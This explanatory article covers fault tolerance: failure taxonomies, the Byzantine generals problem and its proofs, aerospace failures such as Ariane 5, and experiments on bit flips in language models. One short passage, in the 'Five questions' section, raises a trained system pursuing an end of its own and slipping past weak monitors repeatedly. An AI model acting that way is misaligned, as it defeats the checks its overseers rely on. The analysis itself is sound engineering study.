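# How Learned Systems Fail: Crashes, Wrong Answers, Wrong Goals and the Byzantine Fault Model

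## From stopping to arbitrary behaviour: the kinds of failure

Fault tolerance is the part of computer engineering concerned with keeping a system in service when some of its components go wrong. The difficulty depends largely on what a faulty component does. A robot that carries medicines around a hospital might freeze in a corridor, where a nurse finds it and delivers the medicine. Or it might walk to the wrong room, open its drawer and log the delivery as complete. In the second case its legs, balance and navigation all work, and nobody learns of the mistake until a patient misses a dose.

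Engineers of distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages, have long ranked failures on a scale from those where a faulty component stops to those where it may do anything, which they call Byzantine. They developed the scale for processors, networks and conventional programs. Neural networks, the learned programs behind most current AI, also fail, and the position of their failures on the scale affects which of the engineers' protections will help.

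### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives separate meanings to "failure", "error" and "fault", which everyday English uses more or less interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. For example, a flipped bit in the robot's memory is a fault, the wrong room number it produces in the route plan is an error, and the delivery to the wrong room is a failure.

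The chain from fault to error to failure can stop at any step. A flipped bit in the robot's map stays dormant if it affects only a wing the robot never visits, and a wrong room number does no harm if the planner overwrites it before the robot sets off. The chain can also continue beyond the robot, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. The robot's wrong delivery is a fault in the hospital's medication system and may cause an error in a patient's chart.

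Faults need not be physical. Many are mistakes made during development, either in the design or in the specification, the statement of correct behaviour against which people judge a system. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system is meant to do, which the specification may describe badly. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail, and the failure may become apparent only through its consequences. They concede that this makes some failures "subjective and disputable". A trained robot, for example, can run exactly as built, with its hardware and code working correctly, and still do something its developers never wanted. By this definition the robot has failed, and the fault lies somewhere in its development.

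### The scale

The table below roughly follows the order of failures in lecture notes on distributed systems from the University of New South Wales (UNSW). The last row covers Byzantine failures.

| Kind of failure | What the faulty component does | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Works correctly until it halts | Freezes in the corridor |
| Omission | Leaves some requests unanswered | Ignores an occasional call |
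| Timing | Responds correctly, but too early or too late | Brings the morning dose at noon |
| Wrong value | Responds with the wrong content | Brings the dose to the wrong room |
| Arbitrary | Anything, including all of the above | Reports one position to the ward and another to the pharmacy |

A component that has crashed permanently omits every later response, and an omitted response is in effect one that comes infinitely late. So in the rows down to timing, each kind of failure includes those above it. Wrong values fall outside this nesting, since a component can return one on time. Arbitrary behaviour includes all of these kinds. The scale therefore measures how much misbehaviour a designer has to allow for, not how much harm results, which Avižienis and colleagues grade separately. A robot that freezes in front of a fire door may do more harm than one that visits the wrong room.

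A failure can change kind as it passes from one level of a system to the next. If interference corrupts two bits of a message and the receiver's error-detecting code catches the damage, the receiver discards the message, so a wrong value becomes an omission. Engineers cause such changes on purpose, for example by running two processors on the same instructions, comparing the results and halting both at the first mismatch. This turns most wrong values into crashes but requires twice the hardware. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) describes systems for railways, factories and spacecraft that rely on this kind of self-checking. However, the comparison can't detect a mistake that both processors make.

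### Stopping in a way that others can detect

*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes the most benign kind of faulty component. A fail-stop processor halts in response to any internal failure, before the effects become visible. Schlichting and Schneider looked for ways to build processors that do this with high probability, accepting that a few failures will still have visible effects.

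For the rest of the system to take over, it also has to know that the processor has halted. UNSW makes this the dividing line: clients can tell that a fail-stop server has halted, and they cannot tell that a fail-silent one has. (Usage varies. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if it only ever halts, whether or not anybody can detect the halt.)

Even stopping, the mildest failure on the scale, is easy to detect only under assumptions about time. Suppose that computer P sends a message to computer Q and waits for the reply. If no message takes longer than Δ, and Q never takes longer than σ to react, then a wait of more than 2Δ + σ means that something has failed. If P can also rely on the network never to fail, it can conclude that Q has failed. Powell points out that without such time limits, P cannot tell whether Q has stopped or whether Q or one of the messages is just very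 slow.

"Silent failure" has two meanings. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a failure in which no output arrives at all. In writing on machine learning, it usually means that wrong output arrives with no signal that anything is wrong. The second meaning is the one that matters for neural networks, and the term has that meaning from here on. Tuesday's robot failed silently in this sense, but Monday's did not, because it simply stopped.

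### Two senses of "Byzantine"

Many computer scientists use "Byzantine" for any behaviour by a faulty component. Michael's lecture slides, *Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, give "general" and "arbitrary" as other names for such faults, under which faulty machines can send any message and collude. This broad sense covers software bugs that produce wrong results as well as machines under an attacker's control.

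In the strict sense, a fault is Byzantine only if it shows different symptoms to different observers. Avižienis and colleagues use the word this way, for failures that users perceive inconsistently, and they note that some users may even perceive correct service. MIT's distributed systems lecture notes, *Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2024), give an example. A teacher writes "A" to a grade file, corrects it to "B" and tells a colleague that the file is ready. A faulty server then shows "B" to the teacher and "A" to the colleague. Both grades are plausible, so neither person has reason to complain.

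In the strict sense, a Byzantine fault is one in which a component sends different values to different peers, which it can do without malice. The healthy peers may then reach different conclusions even though each follows its instructions perfectly. Had they all received the same wrong value, they would have started from the same evidence and could have outvoted the faulty component. In *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (2003), Driscoll, Hall and colleagues complained that misconceptions persisted about the nature and reality of Byzantine faults, and responded by describing failures that engineers had observed in real equipment.

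Tuesday's robot was Byzantine in the broad sense only. Anyone who had watched it would have seen it enter the same wrong room.

### A fault model is an assumption

Before engineers can guarantee that a system will survive faults, they have to specify which faults. A fault model is their assumption about how components may misbehave, usually with a limit on how many do so at once. The guarantee holds only while that assumption is true. For example, if a system is designed to tolerate one crash, there is no guarantee that it will survive a component sending out wrong numbers instead.

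Powell calls the probability that such an assumption holds in reality its coverage, and relates it to dependability as follows, where X is the assumption:

Pr(system works) = Pr(system works, given X) × Pr(X holds) + ε

The small term ε covers cases where the system works even though X is false. Ignoring ε, the probability that the system works cannot exceed the probability that X holds. A mathematical proof can raise the middle factor to 1, but it does not raise Pr(X holds).

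The most pessimistic fault model, in which components may do anything, can make a system less reliable. The assumption can hardly be false, but designing for it takes more units, and each extra unit can fail. Powell considers units that fail on average once in five years, on a mission of ten hours. If failing units always crash cleanly, a pair in which either unit can carry on alone is lost in about one mission in 19 million. If one unit failure in a hundred takes some other form, and any such failure brings down the pair, it is lost in about one mission in 220,000. Four units, the number needed to tolerate one arbitrary fault, are lost in about one mission in 3.2 million, however the faulty unit behaves. On these figures, the pair is more reliable than the four units only if fewer than about one failure in 1,750 is something other than a clean crash. Whether such failures are that rare depends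 on the equipment, not on the design of the protocol.

The sums also depend on units failing independently. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a separate way for a fault model to be wrong when each component misbehaves just as the designers expected, but several do so together.

Even the Byzantine model has limits. It allows a faulty component to behave arbitrarily, but it restricts how many components can be faulty. MIT's notes assume that an attacker fully controls the faulty servers and knows the code on the healthy ones. They also assume that no more than a set number of servers are faulty, that the cryptography is not broken and that the clients behave correctly. Kopetz (2004) therefore wanted designers to state their fault hypothesis precisely and to prepare a "never-give-up" strategy in case it is violated.

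### What a neural network is

A neural network is a program that consists mostly of arithmetic on a large set of stored numbers, called weights, of which a large language model has billions. An input, such as a sentence or a camera image, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. The intermediate results, called activations, last only while the network is working on that input. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the weights during training. The network produces an output, a formula or another program scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. This repeats over a very large number of examples, and afterwards the weights normally stay fixed. A trained language model computes a probability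 for every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. The surrounding software samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because of sampling, the same weights can give different answers to the same question.

The network completes its multiplications and produces an output whether or not the training examples prepared it for the input, so nothing in this procedure resembles a crash. A language model can output "I don't know", but this is an output like any other, and training has to make it likely in the right places. *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter on machine learning systems, contrasts this with traditional software, which often fails visibly, with a crashed server or an error message. One of its examples is the fatal accident of May 2016 in which Tesla's driver-assistance system,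 Autopilot, kept running but did not distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky behind it.

The contrast is one of degree, because conventional software can also fail silently. The same chapter describes a fault at Facebook in which conventional data-processing software sometimes computed a size of zero for valid files, so entries went missing from the output database. One should expect neural networks to fail silently unless somebody has added a check.

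### Five questions

The scale sorts failures by what users observe. For learned systems, it also helps to know what the wrong behaviour achieves and how many copies of the system share it. Five questions cover all of this, and they apply equally to a flight computer and a language model.

1. Does the system stop? If it does, a spare can take over. If it carries on, its wrong output may reach people and other programs before anyone intervenes.

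2. Does anything signal the failure? The signal can come from the system itself or from a separate monitor. Monitors have failures of their own, since they can raise false alarms or miss a real fault.

3. Do different observers see different things? This is the test for a Byzantine fault in the strict sense. It needs some care with language models, because sampling gives two users different wordings, and sometimes different answers, when nothing has broken.

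4. Does the wrong behaviour serve an end? The taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues has a place for malicious objectives, but they belong to the people who planted the fault. A trained system may itself act in pursuit of something, and may keep all its skill while doing so. Random corruption gets past a weak check only by chance, whereas behaviour that serves an end can get past it repeatedly. MIT handles the matter by designing for the worst case, a single attacker who directs all the faulty servers, on the reasoning that a defence against this will also deal with ordinary bugs.

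5. Do all copies share it? Replicas, several copies that do the same job, protect against a fault in one of them. They do not protect against a common-mode fault, which is present in several at once. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a directive, which *Robust AI* quotes, about the four main generator control units of the Boeing 787. If a crew powered them up together and left them on for 248 days, all four would enter failsafe mode at the same time and the aircraft would lose all its AC power. Each unit would have shut down in an orderly way, as a good component should. Copies of a neural network normally run on identical weights, so a flaw from training is present in every one of them, while a bit that flips in one machine's memory affects that machine alone.

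## Flight computers and the Byzantine generals problem

A computer that moves an aircraft's control surfaces has to keep working when parts of it fail. In the 1970s, engineers at SRI International, a research institute in California, worked on such a computer for NASA, called SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance). According to the encyclopaedia article *Byzantine fault*, John Wensley proposed using several general-purpose computers that would exchange messages in pairs and reach a consensus even if some were faulty.

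Flight computers need to reach a consensus because even healthy ones start with slightly different numbers. Each keeps its own clock and reads the sensors at a slightly different time. If all of them are healthy, they can swap readings and average them. But a computer with a Byzantine fault in the strict sense might report a pitch angle of 5 degrees to one neighbour and 50 degrees to another. The two neighbours would then compute different averages and might send different commands to the control surfaces.

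Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out how many computers it takes to prevent this. They called the goal interactive consistency. Every healthy computer must end up with a list that has one value for each computer in the system, such that:

1. all healthy computers hold the same list;
2. the entry for each healthy computer is the value it really had.

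The entry for a faulty computer can be anything, as long as all the healthy ones record the same entry. They don't have to identify which computer is faulty.

Most people associate the problem with Lamport, but he calls this unfair in his note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. The SIFT staff had formulated the problem before he came to SRI, although he had already discovered Byzantine faults himself. Shostak found the solution for four computers and the general impossibility result, and Pease extended the solution to larger numbers of computers.

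Two years later, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined an army camped around an enemy city. Its generals can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent. The commander stands for any unit that supplies a value, such as a sensor, and the lieutenants stand for the computers that use it. If every computer takes a turn as commander, the result is interactive consistency. Lamport admits in his note on the paper that the main reason for writing it was to give the problem its new name.

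### Why three cannot agree

Pease and colleagues proved that no procedure can guarantee agreement between two working computers when a third may send false messages, even though the working computers are in the majority. The proof, for three computers A, B and C, goes as follows.

Suppose a procedure works whenever at most one of the three computers is faulty. It specifies what each healthy computer sends in each round, given what it has received so far, and what it finally records as C's reading. Consider three cases in which A's own initial reading stays the same from case to case, as does B's.

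| Case | C's reading | What the faulty computer sends |
|---|---|---|
| B is faulty | 1 | Whatever a healthy B sends in the case where A is faulty |
| A is faulty | 2 | Whatever a healthy A sends in the case where B is faulty |
| C is faulty | Does not matter | To A, what C sends A when B is faulty; to B, what C sends B when A is faulty |

The first two rows refer to each other, but this isn't circular because what a computer sends in one round depends only on earlier rounds. One can therefore write out both cases together, one round at a time.

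1. When B is faulty, A and C are healthy and C's reading is 1. The procedure works, so A records 1.
2. When A is faulty, B and C are healthy and C's reading is 2, so B records 2.
3. When C is faulty, A receives exactly the messages that it receives when B is faulty. C's messages to A match because the table makes them match. B's first message matches too, since it depends only on B's own reading. In the same way, B receives the messages that it receives when A is faulty. Having seen nothing different in the first round, A and B send nothing different in the second, and so on for every later round.
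4. So when C is faulty, A records 1 and B records 2. Both are healthy, and they disagree. The procedure does not work after all.

The argument holds however many rounds of messages the computers exchange. It also extends to larger groups. Six computers cannot withstand two faulty ones, because they can be divided into three pairs that take the places of A, B and C. In general, 3f computers cannot withstand f faulty ones.

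Settling for rough agreement does not help either. Lamport and colleagues show that three generals with one traitor among them cannot even ensure that the loyal generals attack within ten minutes of each other. They also warn against informal arguments in this field, because they have seen plausible "proofs" of false results.

### Four generals and one traitor

Four generals are enough to tolerate one traitor. In the algorithm by Lamport and colleagues, the commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each then obeys the majority of the three reports he has. A lieutenant treats a missing message as "retreat".

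Suppose first that the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor.

1. The commander sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3.
2. Lieutenant 1 tells Lieutenants 2 and 3 that the order was "attack".
3. Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenants 1 and 3 the same.
4. Lieutenant 3 tells Lieutenants 1 and 2 that the order was "retreat".
5. Lieutenants 1 and 2 each hold two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", and they attack, as the commander ordered.

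Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, and all three pass on what they heard.

| | From the commander | From the other lieutenants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 1 | Attack | Retreat (from 2), attack (from 3) | Attack |
| Lieutenant 2 | Retreat | Attack (from 1), attack (from 3) | Attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | Attack | Attack (from 1), retreat (from 2) | Attack |

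The traitor can influence which order the lieutenants choose, but he cannot make them choose different orders, because all three end up with the same three reports. Even if he sends three different values, so that none has a majority, any fixed rule gives all three lieutenants the same answer. If the values are numbers, the rule can be to take the median. Some methods for training neural networks on many machines combine results in a similar way.

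Lieutenant 1 cannot tell the two situations apart. In both, he has two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", the latter from a colleague who may be lying or passing on a lie. With only two lieutenants, each would have two conflicting reports and no majority to settle which order to follow.

The exchange takes nine messages for a single order. For four computers to share four readings, each must act as commander once, which takes 36 messages. The number of messages rises steeply with the number of traitors. Withstanding two traitors takes seven generals and three rounds, and the last round alone needs 120 messages. Fischer and Lynch proved that any solution for f traitors can need f + 1 rounds, so some of this growth is unavoidable.

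### What each assumption costs

The number of units a designer needs to tolerate f failures depends on what the faulty units can do. If they always stop and the others can detect it, f + 1 units are enough, because one will still be running. If they can return wrong results, the designer needs f + 1 healthy units to outvote the f faulty ones, for a total of 2f + 1. This assumes that the voter doesn't fail and that all the healthy units work from the same input, but a faulty sensor can send them different values. Without a trusted source of identical inputs, the units have to reach agreement among themselves, which requires 3f + 1 units.

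Signatures reduce the number of generals needed to tolerate a traitor, because they stop a traitor from misreporting what somebody else said. Suppose there are only three generals, and a traitorous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other. When the lieutenants show each other their orders, both see two contradictory orders that only the commander could have signed. Both then know that he is the traitor, and both follow the same fixed rule, such as retreating.

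A simple signature is enough if the only danger is random malfunction. Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message by a secret odd number, dividing the result by a large number P and keeping the remainder. A broken computer would produce the right signature about once in P attempts. The designer needs proper cryptography to protect against an intelligent attacker.

With signed messages, loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors, although with f traitors and fewer than f + 2 generals, there are not two loyal generals who could disagree. Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives 2f + 1 instead. With that many computers, the healthy ones are also a majority, which they must be to outvote the faulty ones after agreeing on the inputs.

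| What the designer assumes | Units needed for f faulty ones | f = 1 | f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty units stop, and the others can tell | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Faulty units may return wrong results; inputs are identical and a trusted voter compares outputs | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Units must agree among themselves, without signatures, within known time limits | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The same, with signatures | f + 2 to agree; 2f + 1 to outvote the faulty units as well | 3; 3 | 4; 5 |
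| Signatures, but messages may take any length of time | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |

### Time limits

Popular accounts often give the figure 3f + 1 without its conditions. Even Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, wrote in the RISKS Digest (2005) that "any correct algorithm" needs roughly that many processors, and did not mention signatures or clocks.

Pease and colleagues assumed that messages arrive with negligible delay and that the receiver always knows who sent them. The 1982 paper makes a weaker assumption, that a general can detect the absence of a message. In a real system, this requires an upper limit on message delay, μ, and clocks that never differ by more than some amount, τ. If a computer is due to begin generating a message at time T, the receiver can stop waiting at T + μ + τ on its own clock. Keeping the clocks synchronized while some computers are faulty is as hard as the generals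 problem. But Lamport and colleagues report that without such clocks, or something equivalent, no procedure works, even if traitors do nothing worse than withhold messages.

An aircraft with fixed wiring can meet these conditions, but the internet cannot. Castro and Liskov (1999) presented an algorithm for ordinary networks in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. They wrote that earlier algorithms either relied on time limits or were too slow to use. Their algorithm needs 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones, even though it authenticates messages.

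An example from an MIT lecture shows why 2f + 1 servers would not be enough. There are three servers, F, G1 and G2, of which F is faulty, and a client accepts any answer that two of them give. All three store the value A. The client then changes it to B. F and G1 confirm the change, but the message to G2 is late, and the client can't wait for G2 because G2 might be the faulty one. Later the client asks for the value. G1 misses the request, G2 returns A because it hasn't received the change, and F also returns A, even though it confirmed the change to B. The client therefore accepts A, which is out of date.

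This can't happen with four servers and three matching answers, because any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is healthy. The journal version of Castro and Liskov's work, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, describes the algorithm as safe on networks like the internet, meaning that healthy replicas don't give contradictory results. The service can still stall until delayed messages get through.

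### Byzantine faults in real aircraft

Ladkin recalls that practitioners were slow to take Byzantine faults seriously, perhaps partly because the remedies used so many processors. Driscoll and colleagues answered with cases from the field. One unnamed type of aircraft had enough redundancy, in theory, for at least two Byzantine faults, but nobody had designed the system specifically to tolerate them. Each fault disabled two or three supposedly independent units at once. If these had been separate random hardware failures, the probability of two at once in the reporting period would have been 5 × 10⁻¹³, and of three, 6 × 10⁻²³. After several incidents, the engineers concluded that the failures had a common cause. They found a fix a few days before the whole fleet would have been grounded. The incident reports are not public, so outsiders have only this summary.

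NASA's *Test Stories* describes a Space Shuttle failure with a known physical cause. On 13 May 2008, while the shuttle was loading fuel for mission STS-124, one of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the rest, and the countdown had to stop. During troubleshooting the last two also began to disagree with each other, so no two of the four computers agreed, although all four were healthy.

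The fault was a cracked diode in a box that sent data to all four computers over a shared cable. As the crack opened, some of the electrical pulses became too short. Whether a computer registered a short pulse depended on the sensitivity of its receiver, which varies with manufacture, temperature and supply voltage. Computer 4 had the least sensitive receiver and lost the pulses first. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll calls such a signal "1/2" because some receivers read it as 0 and others as 1. Lamport and colleagues had warned in 1982 that processors reading an input from the same wire may not all get the same value.

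Four computers were enough to tolerate this fault, according to NASA, but the fault-handling software was badly designed. A similar problem had appeared in a laboratory some 25 years earlier, when a technician fitted the wrong resistors to a data cable and the computers split two against two.

Safeguards can make the damage worse. NASA also describes tests on TTP/C, a communication system for cars that has been used in aerospace. Researchers irradiated one of its controller chips, and some of the resulting errors made the chip transmit slightly too early or too late. Receivers with fast clocks accepted an early message that receivers with slow clocks rejected. The system's membership logic, which was meant to keep the computers' information consistent, then stopped the two groups from communicating with each other. Driscoll therefore considers mechanisms that let computers vote one another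 out inherently dangerous.

On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei. The aircraft stopped ten metres from the end of the runway. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) attributes the shutdown to the Byzantine generals problem and argues that Lamport's solution would have prevented it.

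### Silence and wrong content

A crash is the only failure that a program can detect without any knowledge of the task. For example, each computer can send an "I am alive" message every second, and a monitor can flag any computer that misses several in a row as possibly crashed. The same monitor would work for flight control or payroll because it doesn't check whether answers are right.

A monitor that only checks for "I am alive" messages can't detect a faulty computer that keeps sending them. *Muteness Failure Detectors* (Doudou, Garbinato and Guerraoui, 1999) considers a process that still sends these messages but no longer sends the ones its task requires. To catch it, the monitor has to know which messages those are.

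Detecting wrong content requires still more knowledge. In the story of the generals, a lieutenant who passes on "attack" is lying if he heard "retreat", but his message looks the same as an honest one. Only someone who knows what he heard and the rules of the exchange can tell that he lied. In *Encapsulating Failure Detection* (2002), Doudou, Garbinato and Guerraoui argue that Byzantine failure detection therefore can't be a self-contained module, although crash detection can. The most they offer is a "grey box", which separates out part of the detection and leaves the rest tied to the particular algorithm.

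Engineers can get around this by running the same task on several machines and accepting the majority's answer. This is called masking, and it hides the effects of a limited number of faults. *The Fault Detection Problem* distinguishes it from detection, which identifies the faulty component so that someone can repair it. Masking works without a written description of the right answer only because engineers assume that most of the machines produce it.

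In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket because its autopilot's designers expected a failed GPS unit to stop sending positions. The ship lost its GPS signal soon after leaving Bermuda, but the unit kept sending estimates based on the ship's earlier position, speed and heading. Over more than a day the ship drifted 17 miles off course. Ladkin points out that the crew could have checked its position with a second navigation system on board.

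### Ariane 5: two units that stopped together

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in almost the opposite way. It had two guidance units, one active and one on standby, each designed to shut down if its software met any exception, meaning an operation it could not carry out. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes how the rocket failed on 4 June 1996.

About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the standby unit tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The number was too large, so the unit shut down. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, which had the same hardware and software, shut down for the same reason. The main computer now had no working unit to switch to. It also treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data, and swivelled the engine nozzles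 to correct a deviation that had never happened. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

The calculation had no purpose by then. It belonged to a routine for aligning the guidance unit before launch. Engineers had kept the routine from Ariane 4, where it continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 the number always stayed within range, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The programmers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error but protected only four, to limit the load on the processor. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. According to the Board, such a test would have exposed the fault.

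The Board traced the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching to the twin makes sense after such a failure, but not after a common-mode fault like this one. The Board noted that the rule led to the shutdown of "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

The Board therefore recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best estimate. This was good advice for Ariane 5, since the rest of the unit's calculations were correct. But the GPS on the *Royal Majesty* also kept sending its best estimates, and the ship ran aground on a shoal because of them. Whether a failing unit should stop depends on whether there is a working spare and whether whoever receives an estimate knows that it is only an estimate.

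The shuttle and the rocket differ on almost all of the five questions. The shuttle's faulty box kept transmitting, nothing in its signal marked it as faulty, and its four receivers got different data. Ariane's guidance units shut down, and the exception clearly signalled trouble, although the main computer misread what came next. The shuttle's fault was in one component, while Ariane's was in every copy of the guidance unit. The wrong behaviour served no purpose in either case.

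### What the theory takes for granted

The theorems on Byzantine agreement hold for any behaviour by the faulty parts, but they depend on three things that the designer has to supply.

The number of faulty parts must be limited, though repairs can loosen the limit. Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* describes a system that regularly restores its replicas, so the requirement that fewer than a third become faulty applies to a short window rather than the system's whole life.

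The theorems require the number of faulty computers to stay within that limit whatever the cause, so a single common-mode fault can exceed it. Adding identical units to Ariane 5 would not have helped. To avoid shared faults, MIT's lecture assumes servers with different operating systems and different implementations of the service, but separately written programs may still fail together. The blog post *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), which discusses Castro and Liskov's paper of the same name, points out that developers are prone to similar mistakes. An experiment with 27 independently written versions of one program found many shared failures, and researchers have also found correlated errors in language models.

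Finally, the model requires a known correct behaviour. A loyal general is defined as one who carries out the algorithm, so "faulty" has no meaning until somebody has written the algorithm. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from bringing about a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan, which is hard to do precisely. Their algorithm instead guarantees that loyal generals act on the same information. If a broken sensor supplies a meaningless number, the algorithm ensures only that every healthy computer uses that same number.

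## Random bit flips in language models

A computer stores every number as a row of bits. Cosmic radiation, voltage noise and ageing parts occasionally flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Engineers call this a soft error if it changes the data without damaging the hardware. A language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has more than 100 billion bits that could flip. Many of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run such models store extra check bits, called an error-correcting code, and use them to repair a single flip in a word of memory. The code can't repair two flips in the same word, and it doesn't cover all the circuits that do the arithmetic.

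Bit flips are simpler to assess than most faults in a neural network, because experimenters can compare the damaged network with an undamaged copy. With most other faults, people can argue about what the network should have done.

Early experiments of this kind, including those by Li and colleagues in 2017 and Hong and colleagues in 2019, used classifiers, which assign an input such as an image to a category. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) attributes neural networks' reputation for tolerating random flips mainly to studies of classifiers, and tests whether language models also tolerate them.

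### How a fault-injection experiment works

The experiments by Sun and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Run the undamaged model on a set of tasks and record its score. Random sampling is off, so the model always outputs the most probable token and the same input gives the same output.
2. Pick a location in the network at random.
3. Flip bits there. For a memory fault, flip two bits of one stored weight, since error correction would repair a single flip. For a computation fault, flip one or two bits of one activation while the model is computing a token.
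4. Run the task again and compare the result with the clean run.
5. Undo the damage and repeat with another location.

Each run has only one fault, because two independent faults are very unlikely in the few seconds a run lasts. If the final answer is still right, the fault was masked. If the answer is wrong and nothing raised an error, the result is silent data corruption.

### One flip in detail

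Many language models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. The value of a weight is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction/128)

The weight 0.5 equals 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these eight bits gives 11111110, which is 254. The weight is now 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Other flips do much less:

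| Bit flipped in the weight 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |

Experiments confirm that flipping the highest exponent bit does the most damage. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit position at a time in Phi, a small Microsoft model, while it answered yes-or-no questions. Flips of the highest exponent bit reduced its accuracy from 84% to about 63%, whereas flips of any other bit left it above 80%. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) reports an average loss of 46.3% for this bit and at most 3.4% for any other in a model that generates video.

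The number format therefore affects how much harm a flip does. Another 16-bit format, float16, has only five exponent bits, and the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. A flip in an 8-bit integer weight can change it by at most about half the format's range. Sun and colleagues found that bfloat16 was the most fragile of the three floating-point formats they tested, while models with 8-bit or 4-bit integer weights kept nearly all their performance.

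### Distorted and subtly wrong answers

Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults. Performance fell by an average of 2.28% relative to the clean runs. The largest loss was 13.09%, when they corrupted weights in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and gave it grade-school maths problems. Scores on multiple-choice questions fell by 1.65% on average, and scores on tasks with written answers fell by 3.2%.

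The averages are low because most flips leave the answer intact. Sun and colleagues divided the wrong outputs into distorted outputs, which contain repeated or meaningless tokens, and subtly wrong outputs, which are readable but contain incorrect information. The breakdown below is for the maths problems, on which they compared Qwen2.5-7B with Falcon3-7B.

| Type of fault | Distorted, as a share of all outputs | More common type of wrong output |
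|---|---|---|
| Memory (two bits of a weight) | 13.28% | Distorted for Qwen2.5-7B, subtly wrong for Falcon3-7B |
| Computation (one or two bits of an activation) | 0.89–1.21% | Subtly wrong for both |

Distorted outputs came mostly from flips in the two highest bits, the sign and the top exponent bit, and never from flips confined to the fraction. Two random flips in a 16-bit weight include the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time, close to the 13.28% in the table.

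A short program can detect a distorted output by checking for a token that repeats hundreds of times, but it would need information about the task to detect a subtly wrong one.

A test that checks only the final answer can also miss damage. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes an experiment on a medical language model, using 43 exam questions that it had answered correctly. Flips in the top eight bits of a 32-bit intermediate result changed the chosen answer in 5.8% of trials and the generated text in 84.9%. Flips in the lower 24 bits changed nothing.

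The type of wrong output also depends on the number of flips. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) corrupted weights at rates from one bit in a trillion to one in 10,000. On competition maths, the lowest rates mostly led to fluent answers with faulty reasoning. At higher rates, some answers mixed languages or ended early, and at the highest rates the output was mostly meaningless tokens. On programming tasks the change was abrupt, with all the corrupted outputs meaningless above one flip per billion bits. In a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, that rate amounts to about 100 flipped bits, compared with about one or fewer at the rates typical of memory with error correction.

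### How an error spreads

Almost all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Phi has 32 blocks. The model's activations form a table with one row for each token of the text. Each block has an attention step, which combines information from different rows, and a second step, which processes each row separately.

Both steps consist largely of matrix multiplications. If x is the input table, w the weights and y the output table, then

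y_ij = Σ_k x_ik w_kj

where i is the token and j the column. Suppose a flip changes one weight, w_kj, by an amount δ. For every token i, the output y_ij changes by x_ik δ, so the whole column j is wrong. The next layer uses every column to compute each of its own outputs, so the error then reaches the entire table.

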